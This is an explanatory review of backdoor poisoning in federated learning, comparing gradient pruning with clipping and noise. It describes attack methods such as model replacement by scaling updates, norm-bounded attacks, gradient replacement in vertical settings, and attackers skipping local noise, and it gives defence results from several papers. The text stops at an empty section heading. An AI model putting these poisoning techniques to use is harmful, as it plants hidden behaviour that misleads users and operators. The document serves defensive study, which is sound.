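# Gradient pruning as a defence against backdoor poisoning in federated learning

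## Federated learning, backdoors and how a defence is scored

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing the data over. For example, a maker of phone keyboards can use it to learn which word people tend to type next while their messages stay on their phones. The parties instead exchange numbers computed from their data. A dishonest party can send numbers that plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker chooses on inputs the attacker chooses and normally on everything else. Gradient pruning, one of the proposed defences, keeps the largest of the exchanged numbers and sets the rest to zero. Its proponents expect this to remove most of what a backdoor needs.

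### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" and the averaging procedure that later attacks and defences use as their baseline. In each round of training, a central server picks a random fraction of the clients (the phones or organisations) and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then trains on its own examples. It computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter showing how fast the model's error grows as that parameter increases, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. After some number of these steps, the client subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it now has and sends the difference, called its update, to the server.

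The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the average to the model:

new model = old model + η × (Σ nₖ × updateₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

Here nₖ is the number of examples on client k, and η is a step size that the server sets. Suppose a parameter is 2.0 and η is 1. A client with 100 examples sends an update of +0.3 for that parameter, and a client with 300 examples sends +0.1. The weighted average is (30 + 30) / 400 = 0.15, so the parameter becomes 2.15, and the next round starts from that value.

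Clients' data usually differ a good deal, so honest updates differ too. This helps an attacker, because a server that rejected every unusual update would also reject honest ones. Many designs also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that helps an attacker by letting the server see only the sum of the updates.

### Horizontal and vertical settings

The round described above is an example of horizontal federated learning, in which clients hold different examples with the same features, as when each phone holds text from a different user. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same examples. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) describes a bank that wants a better credit-risk model and works with an e-commerce company that shares many of its customers. The bank has data on whether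 these customers repaid their loans, and the company has data on what they buy.

*Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), describes how training differs in this case. The parties first identify the customers they have in common, using a technique that does not reveal the others. For each batch of shared customers, every party runs its own model on its own features and sends the outputs to the party with the labels (here the bank). The label holder combines the outputs into a prediction, measures the error, and sends each party the gradient of that error with respect to the party's outputs. Each party uses this gradient to update its own parameters. The parties do not send their parameters to each other or to a server for averaging. After training, each party holds one piece of the model, so they have to cooperate for every prediction.

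### Poisoning the data and poisoning the model

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training examples, for instance by mislabelling some of them, and lets training run as usual, whereas in model poisoning the attacker tampers with the update the client sends. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced model poisoning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) notes that it subsumes poisoning by false labels. A client that can send any update can send the one that mislabelled data would have produced.

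An attacker can do much better than poisoning data alone by scaling up its update. With ten clients of equal size and η at 1, averaging reduces each update to a tenth. The attacker therefore trains a backdoored model, takes the difference from the current shared model, and multiplies it by ten before sending it. Late in training the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the new shared model is almost identical to the attacker's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In their word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, an attacker needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, compared with 400 when it only poisoned the data.

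An attacker in vertical federated learning sees only its own features, controls only its own piece of the model, and usually has no labels. But no averaging dilutes its influence, which is why Liu and colleagues treat the horizontal and vertical settings as needing different attacks.

### What the attacker is after

Researchers use the word "backdoor" for attacks with rather different targets, and a defence that stops one of them may not stop the next.

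In the classic backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern of pixels, called a trigger, to some training images and trains the model to give every image containing it a chosen label, such as "bird". Afterwards any picture can set off the backdoor, but only if someone adds the trigger to it first.

A semantic backdoor responds to a feature that already occurs in ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to alter them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes that includes 30 green cars. They also give a more alarming hypothetical example, in which the vision system of every car running the model would classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign, without anyone touching a billboard.

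Another semantic backdoor makes a model read handwritten 7s as 1s, but papers that appear to run this same test differ in the details. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, targeted only the 7s written by selected people, typically about 300 images from 30 writers. They also let honest clients hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted digits, so that honest training counteracted the backdoor. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, cite that attack as their model but flip every 7 in the validation set, 3,000 images in total. This cruder goal is visible in ordinary testing. If 7s made up a tenth of a test set, a fully successful attack would lower the model's normal accuracy by ten percentage points.

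In many of their other experiments, Panda and colleagues draw arbitrary points from the test distribution (500 in their larger setting), give each a random wrong label, and count how many of those labels the final model reproduces. The points share no pattern or feature, so the model presumably has to memorise them one at a time. Unlike a trigger, this attack doesn't give the attacker a way to control new inputs. They call it targeted model poisoning and list the semantic backdoor separately. It is a reasonable stress test, but low attack accuracy on 500 scattered points is weak evidence that a defence would also stop one simple rule that covers thousands of images.

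Untargeted attacks, also called Byzantine attacks, aim to make the model perform badly, not to plant a hidden behaviour. Panda and colleagues count such an attack as a success when the parameters drift so far that training can resume only from an earlier saved copy. An operator who checks ordinary accuracy will notice the damage, and Sun and colleagues set these attacks aside partly because they are easier to detect. Results against them should be reported separately from results against backdoors.

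### Two accuracies, and why one will not do

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. Some papers call it attack accuracy or attack success rate. A good defence keeps main-task accuracy high and backdoor accuracy low.

Main-task accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let one malicious client take part in one round, backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100% while main-task accuracy did not change.

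Backdoor accuracy alone is just as misleading, because a model that learns nothing won't learn the backdoor either. A server that ignored every update would score perfectly. In one CIFAR-10 run with 10,000 clients, 200 of them malicious, Panda and colleagues clipped the updates but switched off momentum, a running sum of past updates that helps training. Attack accuracy was 4.6%, which on its own would suggest that clipping worked very well. But main-task accuracy was only 53%. With momentum on, main-task accuracy was about 31 points higher and attack accuracy reached roughly 66%, so the earlier low attack accuracy was mostly the result of poor training. Extreme pruning carries the same risk, because the model learns neither the main task nor the backdoor as the number of surviving entries approaches zero. Where a defence prevented the model from converging at all, Panda and colleagues rightly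 print "DNC" instead of an attack accuracy.

So backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy have to be reported together. For instance, *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that one clipping setting cut backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without affecting main-task accuracy.

A model without a backdoor can still have a backdoor accuracy above zero. If the attacker's label is "bird" and a tenth of the test images are birds, it will score about 10%, as the failed trigger attacks of Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. A score of 100% is also weaker evidence when the test uses few distinct images. For green cars and their other semantic backdoors, the same researchers tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out photographs.

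Panda and colleagues point out that an attacker can trivially reach 100% success when flipping a single point but will find it hard when flipping a hundred, and that a hundred attackers have an easier time than one. They suggest dividing the fraction of the data that the attackers manage to poison by the fraction of clients they control. Attackers who control 1% of the clients and flip 1% of the examples score 1, and a higher score means they have more influence than their numbers would warrant. Most published comparisons still use plain percentages, so comparing figures from different papers is risky.

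### Clipping, noise and top-k on one vector

The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the update (3, −4, 0, 12) has length √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13.

Clipping scales any update longer than a bound L down to length L. With L = 6.5, the vector is twice the allowed length, so clipping halves every entry. Noise addition adds a random number to each entry, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Top-k pruning, also called gradient sparsification, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.

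| Operation | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −4, 0, 12) | 13 |
| Clipping, L = 6.5 | (1.5, −2, 0, 6) | 6.5 |
| Noise, with draws 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4 | (3.2, −4.1, 0.3, 11.6) | 12.7 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | (0, −4, 0, 12) | 12.6 |

Clipping limits how far an update can push the model without changing the update's direction, so an attacker who multiplies an update by ten loses the benefit of scaling it. Noise changes every entry slightly, including the one that was zero. Pruning limits which entries can move the model, but removing two of the four entries here only reduces the vector's length from 13 to 12.6. Pruning is therefore a poor substitute for clipping against an attacker who relies mainly on large updates.

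*DOPA* (2025), a recent attack paper, describes the usual practice, in which the defender clips an update and then adds noise to it. This method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one participant can affect the result. A meaningful guarantee requires a relatively large amount of noise. Sun and colleagues wanted protection from backdoors, not privacy, so they added only as much noise as seemed to hamper the attack and called the result "weak" differential privacy.

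### Where the pruning happens

A client can prune its own update before sending it. In *Revisiting Gradient Pruning* (2024), Xue, Hu and colleagues used a scheme of this sort, in which each client also stores what it cut and adds it to the next round's gradient (error feedback). The problem for a defence against backdoors is that the malicious client also prunes its own update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered a version of federated learning in which participants are supposed to apply a random mask to their model's parameters. They observed that the attacker can skip this step, or choose a mask that removes only parameters close to zero and so barely weakens the backdoor.

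The server can instead prune once, after averaging, as Panda and colleagues do in SparseFed, so that no client can opt out. Clients still upload full updates, so they save no bandwidth. Pruning after averaging also limits how many parameters change. If 100 clients each choose 1,000 entries to keep, the average may have up to 100,000 non-zero entries, whereas a server that prunes the average to 1,000 entries changes only 1,000 parameters.

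In the vertical setting, the label holder can prune the gradients it sends to the other parties. Liu and colleagues set the small entries to zero and have the label holder save the removed values for later. These gradients are taken with respect to the other parties' outputs, not the parameters of a shared model. Because the honest label holder does the pruning, the attacker receives a sparser training signal, but its own messages are not pruned.

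### From saving bandwidth to hiding data

Gradient pruning was first used to reduce communication, which was the bottleneck in federated learning from the start, and only later to defend against backdoors. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, and they mention earlier work by Shokri and Shmatikov in which participants shared only a subset of their parameters in each round. Top-k selection came from the same line of research. A widely used 2017 scheme, which Liu, Yi and Chen adopt for their defence, compressed gradients more than 300-fold without a reported loss of accuracy.

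Researchers then tried pruning as a defence against the reconstruction of private data. In this attack, someone who sees a client's gradient, typically the server, searches for made-up data that would produce the same gradient, and often recovers something close to the client's real images. Xue and colleagues recount earlier findings that plain top-k pruning protects the data only at extreme settings, such as removing 99% of the entries, which lowers accuracy by about 10%. They attribute this to the largest entries carrying most of the information, so that a gradient that keeps them stays close to the original. Their own method removes some of the largest entries along with many of the smallest.

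In that threat, the client is honest and the server is the potential attacker, whereas a backdoor attack comes from a dishonest participant. The pruning rules can also conflict, because Xue and colleagues protect a client's images by removing the large entries that SparseFed keeps.

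## Clipping and noise, the defences pruning is compared with

A server can clip updates or add noise to them with a few lines of code, so pruning is only worth adopting if it works better. Panda and colleagues compare SparseFed with both, and Liu and colleagues compare their defence for vertical federated learning with noise. The reference figures for clipping and noise come from two older studies, and measurements from 2026 partly confirm them.

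### How clipping weakens a boosted update

An attacker using model replacement has to enlarge its update to offset the averaging. Suppose a server averages 30 clients of equal size, η is 1, and the backdoored model lies a distance of 2 from the current shared model. The attacker sends an update of length 60. If the server clips at L = 3, it shrinks that update twentyfold, and after averaging the update moves the model by 3/30 = 0.1, a twentieth of the distance to the backdoored model. In general, m malicious clients out of n can move the average by at most mL/n per round. Moving the model a twentieth of the distance may produce much less than a twentieth of the backdoor's effect, because a network's predicted labels don't change in proportion to its parameters.

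An attacker who knows L can train a backdoor update that stays within it. In the norm-bounded attack that Sun and colleagues tested, the malicious client trains on the backdoor in stages. After each stage, it pulls its parameters back to within L/30 of the shared model, and at the end it multiplies the difference from the shared model by 30. The resulting update has a norm of at most L, so clipping doesn't change it. The shared model still moves by at most 0.1 per round, but the attacker has searched for the most useful step of that length and can send another whenever the server picks it again. Clipping therefore only slows this attacker down, and the outcome depends on how strongly the honest updates pull the model back between the attacker's turns.

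### The 2019 experiment on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues presented their tests at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 3,383 writers as clients and roughly 100 images per writer. In each round the server picked 30 clients, and each trained a small five-layer network for five passes over its own images. The backdoor made the model classify selected writers' 7s as 1s.

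When they tested defences, one malicious client took part in every round. If clients are selected at random, this corresponds to an attacker controlling 3.3% of them, or about 110 clients. They also tried 0.33%, which puts a malicious client in one round out of ten. Without a defence, the attack weakened as the malicious fraction fell below 1%. They point out that a realistic phone deployment might have ten million clients, so 1% would be 100,000 compromised phones.

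Sun and colleagues tried clipping bounds of 3, 5 and 10 against an attacker who knew the bound and stayed within it. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not. Adding Gaussian noise to every parameter, with the bound kept at 5, weakened the backdoor further and did little harm to the main task.

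Sun and colleagues show both accuracies only as curves and give no percentages in the text. A later team reported that the bound of 3 reduced backdoor accuracy from 89% to 5%. The noise level is ambiguous because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, while the caption of the plot gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of about 0.16, more than six times as much noise. Sun and colleagues also leave open how to choose the bound and the noise level.

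The experiment favoured the defence because only one client in 30 was malicious and the honest clients' correctly labelled 7s counteracted the backdoor. Honest clients' data would counteract it less if the attacker picked inputs that few of them hold. *Attack of the Tails*, by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, has the subtitle "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", a reply to the question in the workshop paper's title.

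### Local and central differential privacy

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Mohammad Naseri, Jamie Hayes and Emiliano De Cristofaro asked whether adding enough noise to give a real privacy guarantee would also stop backdoors. They posted the paper in 2020 and published it at the NDSS security conference in 2022.

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one unit of data. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every set A of possible results,

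P[M(D₁) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) ∈ A] + δ

δ is a small allowance for failure, set to 0.00001 in these experiments. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. With ε = 3, adding or removing the unit can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 20.

Central differential privacy protects each client's whole contribution. The server clips each client's update, averages the updates, adds noise to the average and tracks the total privacy loss over all rounds. This limits how much any one client can change the probability of any result, including a backdoored model. If a backdoored model had a 1% chance of arising without a given client, that client could raise the chance to about 20% at most. This limit is loose, and it gets looser when several clients work together.

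In the local version, each client clips the gradients and adds noise during its own training, so nobody has to trust the server. The guarantee applies to a single training example, so it doesn't cover a client that poisons all of its examples. As Naseri and colleagues warn, an ε of 3 in the local version is therefore a different guarantee from an ε of 3 in the central version.

Weak differential privacy is central differential privacy with less noise and no running count of the privacy loss. Privacy losses add up over rounds. If they are simply summed, 300 rounds at ε = 1 give a total ε of 300, which guarantees practically no privacy.

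### What each defence cost on EMNIST

Naseri and colleagues set out to reproduce the earlier experiment with 2,400 clients holding 100 images each. Each round, the server picked 1% of the clients, one of them malicious. They trained for 300 rounds and averaged five runs. But they changed the backdoor. Their attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its images from black to white and labelled them all 0. Honest clients presumably have few images with that pixel white, so their training does little to counteract this backdoor.

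| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, bound 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping, bound 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Weak differential privacy (bound 5, noise 0.025) | 16% | about 90% |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central differential privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central differential privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

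Main-task accuracy was 94% without an attack. For local differential privacy at ε = 3, one sentence of the paper gives 69% instead of 62%.

Naseri and colleagues report backdoor accuracy of 37% with clipping, 16% with weak differential privacy, 10% with local differential privacy and 6% with central differential privacy, and conclude that the last two defend better than earlier methods. But the 37% comes from the looser of their clipping bounds. With a bound of 3, clipping alone reduced backdoor accuracy to 7%, one point above central differential privacy, and kept about 12 points more main-task accuracy. It beat local differential privacy on both measures. The tighter bound without noise was therefore the better choice for an operator who wanted protection from this backdoor and didn't need privacy. Comparing pruning with clipping at a loose bound can likewise make pruning look better than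 it is.

The benefit disappears quickly in the rows with larger ε. Local differential privacy at ε = 7.5 did worse than clipping at 5 on both measures, and central differential privacy at ε = 8 did no better against the backdoor and lowered main-task accuracy by about seven points.

### Harder tasks and more attackers

Clipping did less well outside EMNIST. On a word-prediction task with comments from 51,548 Reddit users, the attacker wanted the model to complete three sentences about London with a chosen word. Without a defence, backdoor accuracy was 83%, 78% and 81%. Clipping with a bound of 10 lowered these only to 62%, 60% and 70%, and weak differential privacy lowered them to 57%, 55% and 60%. Even central differential privacy, with ε = 1.2, left them at 40%, 39% and 50%. It also lowered main-task accuracy from 19% to about 16%. Naseri and colleagues consider this loss very small, but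 it is about a sixth of the model's accuracy without the defence.

On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets to classify as positive or negative, clipping cut backdoor accuracy from 95% to 43% without reducing main-task accuracy. Central differential privacy with ε = 2.2 cut backdoor accuracy to 15%, but it also reduced main-task accuracy from about 80% to 55%. Guessing gives about 50% if the two classes are balanced, so that model had hardly learned the task.

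More attackers also weaken clipping, as the limit of mL/n suggests. In a version of the EMNIST experiment with 100 clients, all taking part in every round, Naseri and colleagues made half of the clients malicious. Clipping with a bound of 5 lowered backdoor accuracy from 98% to 47% and main-task accuracy from 96% to 91%. Adding noise lowered backdoor accuracy by another five points and main-task accuracy by another seven. On CIFAR-10, with the same share of malicious clients, clipping lowered backdoor accuracy only from 85% to 68%, and main-task accuracy fell from 86% to 78%. No defence should be expected to do well when half of the clients are malicious, but in these runs clipping not only protected less than it did with fewer attackers but also reduced main-task accuracy more.

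### Attackers who skip the noise

Local differential privacy depends on each client adding its own noise, and a malicious client can leave it out. When attackers did this, Naseri and colleagues found that backdoor accuracy rose above its level with no defence. Main-task accuracy still fell, from about 96% to 76% with 30 attackers among 100 EMNIST clients. They attribute the rise in backdoor accuracy to clipping and noise restricting what honest clients can contribute, which gives an unrestricted attacker more influence over the average. Pruning by clients has the same weakness, because a malicious client can skip it.

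More recent tests in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) support this finding. They compared attackers who add the required noise with attackers who don't, using MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. With two malicious clients among the 30 in each round, backdoor accuracy was 41% if they added noise and 89% if they skipped it. With four, it was 82% and almost 100%. With six that all added noise, it reached 97%. So the noise weakened the attack when only a few attackers added it, but gave little protection once they made up a fifth of the round.

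Li and colleagues also found that local noise interferes with other defences. Flame, for example, tries to filter out malicious updates on the server by grouping updates by direction and removing the outliers. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise to them. Against four attackers who skipped the local noise, Flame lowered backdoor accuracy from almost 100% to 11%. Against four who added it, Flame lowered the figure from 82% to 30%, and against six, from 97% to 69%. The local noise made malicious and honest updates look alike. An attacker can therefore choose between a strong update that a filter may catch and a weaker one that the filter often misses. The earlier study didn't measure this drawback of local noise.

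### Why noise costs accuracy

A clipping bound set above the length of most honest updates leaves most of them unchanged. Noise changes every parameter in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking, because the server has no information about which rounds or parameters matter to a backdoor.

Even a little noise per parameter adds up in a large model. If each of d parameters receives an independent random number with standard deviation σ, the total noise has a length of about σ√d. In a model with a million parameters, σ = 0.025 gives noise of length 25, five times the longest update that a clipping bound of 5 allows. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction each round and partly cancels over many rounds, while honest updates continue to point in similar directions. A backdoor survives for the same reason if the attacker keeps sending poisoned updates.

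In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured how much clipping and noise harm a model when there is no attacker. Ten simulated oilfield sites trained a small network of 2,319 parameters to sort network traffic into normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack. The servers clipped each update to a maximum length C, averaged the m updates they accepted, and added noise with standard deviation zC/m to each parameter of the average, where z sets the noise level. With m = 10 and z = 1, the noise has a length of (C/10) × √2,319, or about 4.8C, while the average update can't be longer than C.

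They scored the main task by macro-F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The score was 0.708 without clipping or noise and 0.697 with clipping. With noise and an additional cap on each parameter, it was 0.689 at z = 0.5, 0.680 at z = 1 and 0.615 at z = 2. Moderate noise thus lowered the score fairly little in this small model, but doubling z from 1 to 2 lowered it by a further six and a half points. The formula also shows why small federations suffer most, since the same z would put a hundredth as much noise on each parameter with 1,000 clients as with ten.

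Larger models seem to tolerate less noise. For their tests on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues had to raise ε to 20 to keep the models useful, which allows one example to multiply a result's probability by almost 500 million. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), clients training a language model clipped their updates to a length of 5 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 per parameter. Training became unstable at every higher noise level tested, and even this level clearly degraded the model's ordinary performance. The backdoor still worked every time, but the attacker was the server, so the experiment shows how noise harms the model but gives little evidence about its effect on malicious clients.

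### Clipping against an update of ordinary length

Clipping looks less dependable in the 2026 measurements than it did in 2019. In the oilfield experiment, two of the ten sites were malicious. They put a trigger on half of their examples of attack traffic and labelled these as normal, so that the detector would later classify attack traffic with the trigger as normal. Aljumaily and colleagues clipped updates to the length of a reference update, which the servers computed from a small set of clean data. This bound was tight, since a typical honest update in early rounds was 1.22 times as long as the reference. Clipping reduced backdoor accuracy only from 100% to 99.3%.

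The malicious updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as the reference, so clipping removed little. Attackers also made up a fifth of the clients in each round, compared with one in 30 in the 2019 experiment. No honest site held correctly labelled examples containing the trigger.

When the attackers tripled their updates, backdoor accuracy was 87% without clipping and 5% with it. Clipping can't be the full explanation, though Aljumaily and colleagues credit it for the drop. After clipping, a tripled update still points in the same direction as a plain one and is at least as long, so it should work at least as well. Their servers also reject any update longer than 3.5 times the reference, and three times the typical honest length is 3.66 times the reference. The servers therefore probably rejected many of the tripled updates outright, and clipping weakened the ones that got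 through, so the attackers would have done better not to enlarge their updates.

Adding noise at z = 0.5 to clipping made no difference to the plain backdoor, which stayed at 99%. The servers gained protection only when they also capped how far the averaged update could move each parameter, with lower caps for parameters that the reference update moved less.

| Defence against the plain backdoor | Backdoor accuracy | Macro-F1 without an attack |
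|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 99.3% | 0.697 |
| Clipping and noise, z = 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.696 |
| The same with a cap on each parameter | 41.1% | 0.689 |
| The same with z = 1 | 15.0% | 0.680 |
| The same with z = 2 | 9.1% | 0.615 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.4% | 0.690 |

The trimmed mean in the last row drops the three highest and three lowest values for each parameter before averaging. It suppressed the backdoor better than every combination of clipping and noise, and only plain clipping and the lightest noise kept a higher macro-F1. However, it requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The experiment used one small network and one dataset, and Aljumaily and colleagues chose their main settings on the same data, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

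Clipping and noise remain standard baselines. *DOPA*, for example, includes tests with clipping bounds of 1.0 and 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015. The effect of a bound depends on the length of honest updates, so a bound of 3 leaves an update of length 1 unchanged but shrinks one of length 30 to a tenth of its size. Papers also use different triggers and numbers of malicious clients, a problem that standardised benchmarks such as *BackFed* (2025) address. A fair comparison with pruning therefore needs the same attack, the same model and a tuned clipping bound. The oilfield result gives some reason to expect more from pruning than from clipping alone. There, a cap on each parameter helped where a limit on total length had failed, and pruning also controls which parameters an update can change.

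## Pruning in vertical federated learning: the NUS-WIDE and MNIST experiments

In vertical federated learning, each party keeps its parameters private, so a defender can't use pruning to limit which parameters an attacker changes. It can only prune the gradients that the label holder sends back. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2020 and concluded that it weakens a backdoor without lowering main-task accuracy. A second study a year later, involving two of the same researchers, found the opposite, and an independent benchmark from 2026 found that pruning gives little protection.

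### Why the attacker needs the returned gradients

In the 2020 experiments, two parties hold features and a third holds the labels. One feature holder is malicious and wants the model to give a chosen label to every input with a certain feature. It can learn about the labels only from the gradients it receives.

In the simplest design, each feature holder outputs one number per class. The label holder adds these outputs up and converts the sums into probabilities. The gradient for an example then also has one entry per class:

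entry for class j = pⱼ − 1 if j is the true label, and pⱼ otherwise

Here pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three classes, and the first is correct. The gradient is then (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Only the true label's entry is negative, so the attacker can read the label from the signs.

This shortcut fails if the label holder passes the outputs through its own trainable layers. Liu and colleagues therefore devised an attack called gradient replacement, which doesn't need the labels of the poisoned examples. The attacker needs one example that it knows has the target label. It records the gradient it receives for this example, multiplies it by ten, and uses the result in place of the real gradients of the poisoned examples when it updates its piece of the model. That piece learns to produce outputs that favour the target label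 for the poisoned examples.

A label holder with trainable layers could learn to map these outputs back to the correct labels. To prevent this, the attacker sends random numbers for the poisoned examples during training and sends the real outputs only when the finished model is in use.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could obtain a suitable example. Liu and colleagues consider one label easy to obtain. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, reply that the label holder has no duty to reveal anything about the task, so a feature holder may not even know how many classes there are. The answer probably depends on the case. In the example of the bank and the e-commerce company, an e-commerce employee who had repaid a loan from the bank would know one label.

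### What the label holder prunes

The label holder removes a set share of gradient entries, such as 99%, called the drop rate. The attacker then records an incomplete gradient for its known example. If the label holder has removed every entry of that gradient, the attacker multiplies zeros by ten, and the poisoned examples have no effect on its model in that round.

The attacker's own messages still arrive unpruned, so pruning only makes it harder for the attacker to learn what to send. The attacker could get around this by keeping the last gradient that wasn't all zeros.

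In the simplest design, pruning may not even hide the label. The true label's entry is as large in magnitude as all the others combined, so it is always among the largest. If the label holder keeps only the largest entry for each example, the gradient above becomes (−0.8, 0, 0), which still reveals the label. Pruning hides the label only for examples that lose all their entries, which would happen to many examples if the label holder applied the drop rate to a whole batch.

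Storing the removed values for later also works less well than in horizontal learning, where each value belongs to a parameter that still exists in the next round. In vertical learning, each value belongs to an example, and the next batch contains different examples. The label holder could wait until the same example comes up again, but the model will have changed by then. It could instead add the value to another example's gradient, but this would disturb that gradient much as noise does. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. If they mixed values from different examples, some of the protection may have come from the disturbance rather than the pruning.

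### The two datasets

The first dataset, NUS-WIDE, describes each photograph with 634 image features and 1,000 text features. Liu and colleagues gave the image features to the honest party and the text features to the malicious one. They used five classes: buildings, grass, animals, water and people. The poisoned examples were those whose last text feature equals 1, so the attacker didn't have to alter any inputs. There were 152 such examples among the 60,000 used for training and 102 among the 40,000 used for testing.

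The target label was "buildings", which was correct for three of the poisoned training examples and none of the poisoned test examples. Of the 102 poisoned test examples, 81 belonged to the animal class. A model without a backdoor should therefore rarely label these examples "buildings".

The second dataset was MNIST. Liu and colleagues gave the top half of each image (14 rows) to the honest party and the bottom half to the attacker. The trigger was four white pixels near the bottom-right corner, which they added to 600 of the 60,000 training images and 100 of the 10,000 test images.

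### What the 2020 experiments found

Liu and colleagues first gave the label holder a trainable layer of 32 units. This stopped the backdoor on MNIST but not on NUS-WIDE. It also raised main-task accuracy from 95.7% to 97.1% on MNIST and from 88.5% to 88.7% on NUS-WIDE.

Liu and colleagues then added noise on NUS-WIDE, with the trainable layer in place. Noise with a variance above 0.05 (a standard deviation of about 0.22) clearly weakened the backdoor but also reduced main-task accuracy. Pruning weakened the backdoor with no visible loss of that accuracy. They therefore recommended trainable layers, with pruning as additional protection.

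The evidence for pruning is thin. Liu and colleagues show its results only as curves, so readers have to judge the size of the effect by eye. They repeated the noise experiment 20 times to reduce the influence of chance but mention no repetitions for pruning. The backdoor test set has only 102 examples, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. They may even have measured backdoor accuracy on the training examples, since they say they checked the main task on the test set and the backdoor on "the poisoned dataset", a term that covers both training and test examples.

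Their comparison with clipping is weaker still. They write that clipping was less effective than noise but give no figures. Clipping by the label holder should do little against this attack, because the attacker enlarges the gradient after receiving it. If the label holder halves every gradient, the attacker can multiply by 20 instead of 10. The result is therefore weak evidence about clipping in horizontal learning, where the server clips updates after the attacker has enlarged them.

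Liu and colleagues cite the 2019 paper *Deep Leakage from Gradients* for pruning as a defence, but that paper is about reconstructing private data, so it isn't evidence that pruning stops backdoors.

### The 2021 experiments

In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) tested pruning against a closely related attack. In this design, the parties encrypt the outputs and gradients they exchange. A feature holder sees only the average gradient for its own parameters over a batch, which should make it harder to work out individual labels. But the attacker can replace one encrypted gradient with another without reading either. It overwrites each poisoned example's gradient with that of an example known to have the target label, again multiplied by ten.

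The researchers kept the halved MNIST images, the NUS-WIDE features and both earlier backdoors, and added the CIFAR photographs. The label holder pruned gradients at drop rates from 99.0% to 99.9%. In a second defence, it clipped gradients to a length of 0.2 and added noise with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.1.

This time, pruning left backdoor accuracy high and main-task accuracy low. Liu, Zou and colleagues judge pruning an inferior defence against their attack. On the CIFAR photographs, higher drop rates reduced backdoor accuracy but also sharply reduced main-task accuracy. Noise had the same drawback there.

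They again show the backdoor results only as plots, and the CIFAR test used just 20 images with the trigger, so each image counts for five percentage points. They give figures for a different attack, in which a feature holder tries to infer labels from its average gradients on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, it inferred 89.3% of the labels correctly. With pruning, it still inferred 87.4% correctly, while main-task accuracy fell from 81.5% to 18.2%. Noise reduced correct inferences to 14.4%, but main-task accuracy also fell, to 46.9%.

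Very high drop rates could explain the damage to the main task. A batch of 64 MNIST images with ten classes has 640 gradient entries. If the label holder applies a 99% drop rate to the whole batch, it sends only about six of them, so most images contribute nothing in that round. The second study's use of the simplest design, without trainable layers at the label holder, can't fully explain the different results, because the first study also tested pruning with that design.

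Liu, Zou and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, so they may have had less reason to look for the best pruning settings. With this defence, the label holder trains the model on disguised labels, for example by replacing "dog" with an even mixture of "dog" and "cat", and then translates the predictions back. They report that it suppressed the backdoor about as well as the other defences while keeping main-task accuracy high. Their pruning results are still evidence against the earlier claim, because researchers from the same group used two of the same datasets and the same poisoned features.

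### VFLAIR and how it scores a defence

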